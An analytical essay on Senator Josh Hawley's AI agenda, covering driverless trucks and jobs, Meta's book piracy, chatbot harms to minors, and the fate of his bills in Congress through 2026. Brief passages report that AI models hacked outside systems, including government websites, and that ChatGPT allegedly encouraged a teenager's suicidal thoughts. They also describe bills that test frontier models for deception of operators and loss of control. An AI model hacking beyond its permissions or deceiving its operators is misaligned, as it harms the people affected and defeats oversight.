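Hawley's other objection was that driverless vehicles would be "terrible, terrible for working people". Better safety figures don't address this, because a trucker can lose his job to a driverless truck even if it never crashes. Safety even makes his position worse, because regulators and insurers have less reason to keep a safe truck off the road.

If a switch to driverless vehicles saved even a tenth of the lives that Cato claimed, Hawley's rule reserving driving for humans would lead to about 3,000 more deaths a year than allowing the switch. Hawley has not said how he would weigh those lives against drivers' jobs.

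Hawley could avoid much of the problem by limiting his rule to trucks, taxis and deliveries. His argument about livelihoods applies to those, but it doesn't support his broader statement that "only humans should drive cars and trucks." Most people who drive a car are not paid to do it, so a ban on driverless private cars would protect hardly anyone's livelihood while giving up whatever safety they offer.

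The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, also denied that trucking jobs are in much danger. It cited the American Trucking Associations' estimate that the industry was short of 80,000 drivers in 2021 and could be short of 160,000 by 2030, and argued that driverless trucks would fill the vacancies. They might at first, but 160,000 is less than 5% of the drivers the association counts, and a company that can run trucks without drivers has no reason to stop at filling vacancies.

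### Is a job more than a pay cheque?

Hawley doesn't accept compensation as a substitute for work, though economists usually answer worries like his by saying that the winners from automation could compensate the losers. In *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (2026), Hawley granted that automation in one area may open opportunities in another, but called this "cold comfort" to people who can't follow investment to a new industry or region, or whose skills have lost their value. Bill Gates had predicted that people would not be needed "for most things", and Hawley called that a crisis of meaning. A universal basic income would replace the wages but not the independence, or the sense of having earned a place in society.

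Amodei gave a more political version of this argument in the Axios interview. He said that the balance of power in a democracy depends on ordinary people having leverage through the economic value they create, and that things become "kind of scary" without it. This version seems stronger because it doesn't require every job to be fulfilling. People who live on a state payment funded by a few companies depend on whoever controls the payment, even if it is generous. Yet by June 2026 Amodei was calling for wage insurance and a universal basic income, and Hawley had rejected a universal basic income outright.

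Hawley's view has its own difficulty. If sweeping floors at a data centre isn't a vocation, then sitting in a self-driving truck because the law requires it hardly is either. A protected job would still provide a wage and some bargaining power, but the worker might know that the work was unnecessary. The op-ed avoids this difficulty by asking for less than the speech did. It calls for the government to find out what is happening to jobs and "commit resources to helping working people adapt", and doesn't mention reserving most jobs for humans.

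The American Conservative attacked limits on automation from a nationalist position. It argued that automation would let the country cut immigration without labour shortages, because robots could pick fruit and AI could write the code that companies now assign to H-1B visa holders. It said limits would keep business dependent on cheap foreign labour and help unions, which the magazine regards as part of the left, while China would keep automating and "leap ahead of us technologically".

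The point about migrants is a real problem for a politician who wants less immigration, particularly in farm work, where he would have to say who should pick the crops. It is less persuasive when applied to Hawley's own examples. A machine that replaces a foreign programmer can replace an American one too, and the young workers in the Stanford data are already having trouble getting hired. The point about China confuses limits on using AI with limits on developing it. A rule about who may drive a truck in Missouri doesn't stop an American laboratory from training a better model, although it would shrink the home market for American makers of driverless vehicles.

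### The driving bill

Later in September 2025 Hawley said he was writing a bill to slow the arrival of driverless vehicles. *Lawmakers want driverless vehicle rules in transportation bill* (Yurk, 2025) reports that he wanted human drivers to keep their jobs and AI to help them. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican and former car dealer, had similar doubts about driverless trucks and asked whether anyone would fly in a plane with no pilots. According to the R Street Institute, Hawley planned to call his bill the Autonomous Vehicle Safety Act. Business Insider obtained a draft that required a "human safety operator" in every autonomous vehicle on a public road, which would have ended Waymo's service in its present form.

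Hawley appears never to have introduced the driverless-vehicle bill. When his office published the op-ed in June 2026, it listed six of his AI bills, and none concerned driverless vehicles. He did introduce a smaller bill on the same principle, the Secure Tracks Act, which would require railways to keep human track inspectors while letting them gradually add automated inspection. His office announced it in March (*Senators Hawley and Baldwin Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026).

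In June 2026 Hawley spoke at the Teamsters' closed-door convention in Las Vegas. In the speech, a copy of which Axios obtained (*Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda*), he endorsed the union's call for a law to stop self-driving trucks from replacing commercial drivers and said that workers need "rights over AI in the workplace". The trucking demand is narrower than the one he made at NatCon and fits his argument about livelihoods better, because it doesn't cover private cars.

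The House is moving in the opposite direction. In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta of Ohio introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would let makers of autonomous trucks carry some commercial freight during testing and would override conflicting state rules, according to FreightWaves' *Congress Wants to Put Driverless 80,000-Pound Trucks on the Road*. Overdrive's *Trucker to Congress* (2026) reported in June that the proposed highway funding bill would also set a federal safety standard for driverless trucks. Under the House rules described in CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks is working its way*, manufacturers would have to prove that their trucks are at least as safe as human-driven ones, and the government would cap how many vehicles one remote worker could oversee. These rules address the safety objection but do not protect drivers' jobs.

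### The job-reporting bill

Hawley made more progress on his demand that companies report when machines replace workers. On 5 November 2025 he and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, announced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. The bill would require major companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter, and the department would publish the results, according to *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), from Warner's office. They would have 30 days after each quarter ends to report how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, according to Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill*. The senators cited Amodei's forecast as a reason for the bill, although Hawley's statement credited the unemployment figure to "experts".

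The bill is better designed than the demand in the speech, because counting hires and retraining as well as layoffs would let the public see gains alongside losses. But employers would still have to judge which changes AI caused, which is often unclear even to them. If the Stanford findings are right, layoff figures would also matter less than evidence about hiring, because a company that stops recruiting juniors may have no layoffs to report.

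Steven Horsford, a Nevada Democrat, introduced a House version on 19 June 2026 with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and James Moylan, a Republican from Guam. In his office's *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026), Horsford complained that companies were using AI "as cover to push workers out". If they were, mandatory reports could overstate AI's effect on jobs. Neither version appears to have reached a floor vote, but interest in the subject has grown. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) described a bipartisan pair of senators pressing for better data in July. In October, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced a bill to double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps.

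## Data, children and oversight: the records and the laws

Hawley's claims about data and children rest on court filings and company documents, so they are easier to check than his forecasts about jobs. He said AI models had "been trained on enough copyrighted works" to fill the Library of Congress 22 times, as quoted in The Trichordist's *Senator Josh @HawleyMO Throws Down on Big Tech’s Copyright Theft* (2025).

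### The 22 libraries

The number comes from Hawley's subcommittee hearing on 16 July 2025. Maxwell Pritt, a lawyer for authors who are suing Meta, testified that Meta had pirated "well over 200 terabytes" of books and articles. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Too Big to Prosecute?* (2026), he compared this to 20 times the Library's printed collection. In his opening remarks, Hawley had already said 22 libraries. He had also said that the companies had taken every book and academic article ever written, an early version of the exaggeration he added to his script at NatCon.

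Mann (2025), in *US Senator exposes Big Tech's piracy complicity*, changes Pritt's statement in a list of the hearing's "key revelations". Pritt was talking about files that Meta had downloaded, but Mann writes that AI companies in general trained on over 200 terabytes. Mann also compares the total to the whole Library, while Pritt had mentioned only the printed collection.

Dividing 200 terabytes by 22 gives about 9 terabytes per library, and Pritt's version gives 10. If "well over 200" meant 220, both men could have been using 10. The ten-terabyte library is an old rule of thumb. In *The Immeasurable Library of Congress*, a post he wrote as a technology specialist at the Library, Taylor traces it to a 2000 study by two Berkeley professors, who counted only the print collections and treated every book as plain text. Taylor rejects the unit, partly because a book contains much more than its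 text.

The comparison exaggerates the number of books because the 200 terabytes of pirated files include scanned and illustrated books, which can take up many times more space than their words alone. Some books are probably in the total more than once. According to *Testimony of Maxwell V. Pritt* (2025), Meta downloaded books from the pirate library LibGen in 2022 and 2023, then took another 134 terabytes in 2024 through Anna's Archive, which already contained nearly all of LibGen.

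The result is very different if the Library of Congress is measured by its digital collections. These totaled more than 3 petabytes (3,000 terabytes) in 2012, so Meta's 200 terabytes would have equaled less than 7% of them. This comparison is no fairer, because the collections include video, audio and archived websites. Library staff said they had never estimated how much space the entire holdings would need.

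Hawley could have made the same point better by counting books. Pritt testified in writing that Meta downloaded 2.2 million books in its first experiment with LibGen, and that Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies.

### Piracy, training and fair use

The evidence about what Meta's staff knew is much stronger than the library comparison. Meta considered spending as much as $200 million on licences, then told its negotiators to stop in April 2023. One researcher wrote that pirated material "should be beyond our ethical threshold". According to an internal memo, the AI team got approval to use LibGen, "a dataset we know to be pirated", after the question went up to Mark Zuckerberg. Employees ran the downloads on Amazon's servers so that nobody could trace them to Meta.

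Pritt selected these documents for one side of a lawsuit, and Hawley misread at least one of them, taking an employee's remark about "not letting the bad guys win" as a reference to China. Pritt, his own witness, told him the phrase probably referred to OpenAI and other competitors.

Whether any of this was theft depends on which act is in question. A company can download a pirated book, train a model on it, and upload it to other people, and a court may treat each act differently. Meta did all three. The file-sharing system it used normally sends out pieces of a file while receiving others, and Pritt put Meta's uploads at more than 40 terabytes. (The list from the hearing says more than 50, and attributes them to AI companies generally.)

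Two federal judges in San Francisco had ruled on these questions three weeks before the hearing:

- **Anthropic, 23 June 2025.** Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use. He also held that fair use did not cover the library of pirated copies that Anthropic had built and kept.
- **Meta, 25 June 2025.** Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on training because the authors had not shown that it harmed the market for their books. He judged the downloads by their purpose, which was training, and left the claim about uploading undecided. He also suggested that other authors might win by showing that machine-written books were flooding their market.

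Fox Business's *Senator slams Big Tech's role in 'pirating' copyrighted books for AI training* summarised the rulings as allowing companies to train on books without permission. This summary is roughly right about training, but it leaves out how a company may acquire the books.

On 5 September 2025, the day after Hawley's speech, Anthropic agreed to settle with the authors for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Alsup gave the deal preliminary approval later that month. The settlement compensated authors for the pirated copies and left in place his ruling that training was fair use. Hawley's phrase "the largest copyright theft in the history of the world" is therefore a defensible, if grand, description of the downloading. Applying it to training presumes infringement, which the first two judges to rule on these companies did not find.

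The Supreme Court has not decided whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, and neither ruling binds other judges. Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the hearing that 44 lawsuits were under way and asked Congress to wait for the courts. He argued that the United States had an interest in leading China in AI. Hawley replied that this might benefit American corporations while impoverishing American citizens, and said that if Meta's conduct was legal, Congress should change the law.

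He and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to do so five days later, more than six weeks before the NatCon speech. The Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (2025) says the bill would let anyone sue, alone or in a class action, a company that used their personal data or copyrighted work without "clear, affirmative consent". Companies would also have to name every third party that would see the data. As described, the consent rule goes well beyond piracy, because it would apply even to a book that the company had bought.

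The likely drawback is that only rich companies could afford to clear the rights to millions of works, which would strengthen the firms Hawley most distrusts. Michael Smith of Carnegie Mellon University gave the hearing some reason for optimism, saying that Spotify and Netflix could hardly have existed if the courts had excused music piracy in the early 2000s, because enforcement made a licensed market possible. But listeners choose a licensed song by name, whereas a model draws on millions of works at once, which makes it harder to value each one.

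### The two cases about minors

Reuters published the story about Meta's chatbot rules on 14 August 2025. The rules allowed a chatbot to hold romantic or "sensual" conversations with a child, though they barred some sexual descriptions of children under 13. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved them. Meta confirmed that the rules were genuine but said the examples in them were mistakes that contradicted its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked. It also admitted it had enforced its rules inconsistently.

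Hawley described the rules accurately. They are good evidence of what Meta's staff were willing to permit, but they don't show how many children had such conversations.

The ChatGPT case was less certain when Hawley cited it, because Matthew and Maria Raine had sued OpenAI in a California court just nine days earlier. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died in April 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI released the model without adequate safety testing. Their claims include wrongful death and defective design. Matthew Raine testified before Hawley's subcommittee later in September.

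OpenAI first expressed sympathy and acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. In its formal answer in November 2025, it denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said Adam had been at risk before he used the product and had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be partly true, since a system can recommend a helpline many times and still make things worse. The legal dispute is over causation and design, and Hawley treated causation as settled in his speech.

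States have since joined the litigation over chatbots and children. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). They sued under consumer-protection law, so they did not have to wait for Congress.

### What Congress has done

Hawley has sponsored or cosponsored a bill for each of his demands on data, liability, children and inspection. None appears to have become law.

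| Demand | Bill | Main mechanism | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property rights in data | AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | People can sue over use of their data or copyrighted work without consent | Introduced July 2025; not law |
| Repeal of Section 230 | Sunset Section 230 Act (Durbin, Graham; Hawley a co-sponsor) | Repeals the law two years after enactment | Introduced December 2025; not law |
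| Liability for harm | AI LEAD Act (Durbin, Hawley) | Treats AI systems as products, so that people can sue over defective design or missing warnings | Introduced September 2025; not law |
| Protection of minors | GUARD Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Bans AI companions for minors and requires age checks | Introduced October 2025; not law |
| Inspection of frontier systems | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Developers must submit to federal testing before release | Introduced September 2025; no vote scheduled when its sponsors asked for one in September 2026 |

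The GUARD Act is firmer about age checks than the speech was. Its main drawback is that everyone would have to give up some privacy, because a company can't identify the children among its users without checking the adults too.

The AI LEAD Act probably matters more for cases like the Raines' than repealing Section 230 would. Section 230 concerns users' posts, so it probably doesn't cover replies that a chatbot writes itself. On social media, repeal might lead companies to delete lawful posts to avoid lawsuits. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who wrote the AI LEAD Act with Hawley, has a broader objection to Section 230. At the copyright hearing, he compared pleas for special treatment of AI to those that had persuaded Congress to shield the young internet industry.

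By autumn 2026 Hawley was also worried about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Several companies had disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems, including government websites. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for such hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Roll Call reported that developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, wanted Congress to go further and adopt strict liability, under which a victim would not have to prove recklessness. He warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for humans.

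### How inspection would work

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the inspection bill on 29 September 2025, less than a month after the speech. In the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley said the technology's risks were growing "unchecked and underreported". The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) sets out this procedure:

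1. The bill covers any system whose developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it.
2. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Energy sets up a testing programme.
3. Developers of covered systems must take part. On request, they must hand over the code, the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves.
4. The department tests for "adverse AI incidents", some of it in classified conditions, with experts who try to break the model's safeguards. These incidents include loss of control, deception of operators, threats to infrastructure, use as a weapon by an adversary, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the job market.
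5. The developer receives a report on the risks and safety measures that the testers identified.
6. Nobody may release a covered system, including an open-source one, without meeting the duties in step 3. The fine is at least $1 million for each day of violation.
7. Within 360 days of enactment, the department recommends a permanent system of oversight to Congress, and it updates the plan every year. It must also develop options for dealing with superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation.
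8. The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

The bill doesn't require a model to pass the tests before release. A developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly in every test, and the bill would give the department no power to stop it. The restriction also applies only to release outside the company, so a developer could keep using a dangerous model internally.

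The threshold in step 1 is another weakness, because computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A company that learns to train models more efficiently could build a highly capable one and stay below it. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

The main objection is that regulation would slow American companies while China caught up. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation", and Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Two Republicans on Hawley's own subcommittee, Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa, stressed competition with China at his hearing on AI agents. Hawley and Blumenthal answered in a letter to congressional leaders that the recent hacking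 incidents had removed any doubt about the danger, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

The objection is weak against this bill, which requires information and cooperation but sets no standard for models to meet. The objection would be stronger if the department were slow, because the bill sets no deadline for finishing a test and doesn't specify whether a developer must wait for the results. Security might be a better objection, since a department that held the weights of every leading American model would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

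In September 2026, Hawley's AI proposal was one of three in the Senate with no timetable for a vote, alongside John Kennedy's "kill switch" bill and Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

### State laws

Hawley was right that the Senate had rejected the ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill on 1 July 2025. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the Senate Commerce Committee had earlier rewritten the ban as a condition for receiving federal broadband money, because budget bills can pass with a simple majority only if their provisions concern the budget.

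Supporters of preemption kept trying, but Republican leaders failed to attach it to the annual defence bill late in 2025. In December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the administration still needed Congress or the courts to block state laws.

Later proposals in Congress offered federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have overridden those laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft in September that combined preemption with a federal power to block dangerous models.

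How much the states would lose depends on the wording. DLA Piper's *US Federal* concluded that a draft called the Great American AI Act could override state laws on developers of frontier models but would leave laws on companion chatbots alone. States could then still protect children in the way Hawley wants, but they could lose laws that make developers publish their safety plans. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

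By December the trade had become less popular. None of the three leading federal bills would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called this a remarkable shift. Hawley's fourth demand has held for longer than he asked, although he had plenty of allies and the executive order still threatens the states.

### Stronger bills and a voluntary accord

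The same three bills go further on inspection than Hawley's does. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block a dangerous model, according to Hashim and colleagues:

- **The SAFE AI Act**, a House draft by Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. It would also let the government limit how fast a model's capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
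- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before release and rely on independent organisations for testing.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, also relies on independent testers and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Hawley does not appear to have backed any of the three bills. As a senator, he couldn't sponsor the two House bills, but he could have joined Schiff's, which has no Republican sponsor. Maloy, a Utah Republican, is the only member of Hawley's party behind any of them. Hawley's own bill has one advantage over the SAFE AI Act in that its programme would start within 90 days. It also includes damage to the job market among the risks to test for, although it is hard to see how testers could measure that in a laboratory.

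The White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 AI executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding", including "layers of controls and audits". The administration's AI task force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An outside auditor may well find problems that a company has missed, but a company that ignored the auditor would violate its commitments without breaking any law.

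Hawley held his hearing on AI agents the day after the signing and used it to call for legislation. He invited Sam Altman, who declined; OpenAI said it received the invitation only the Friday before. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said voluntary commitments could be "empty declarations". Hawley and Blumenthal had made much the same complaint in a letter two weeks earlier. Their inspection bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and they would then have to reintroduce it.
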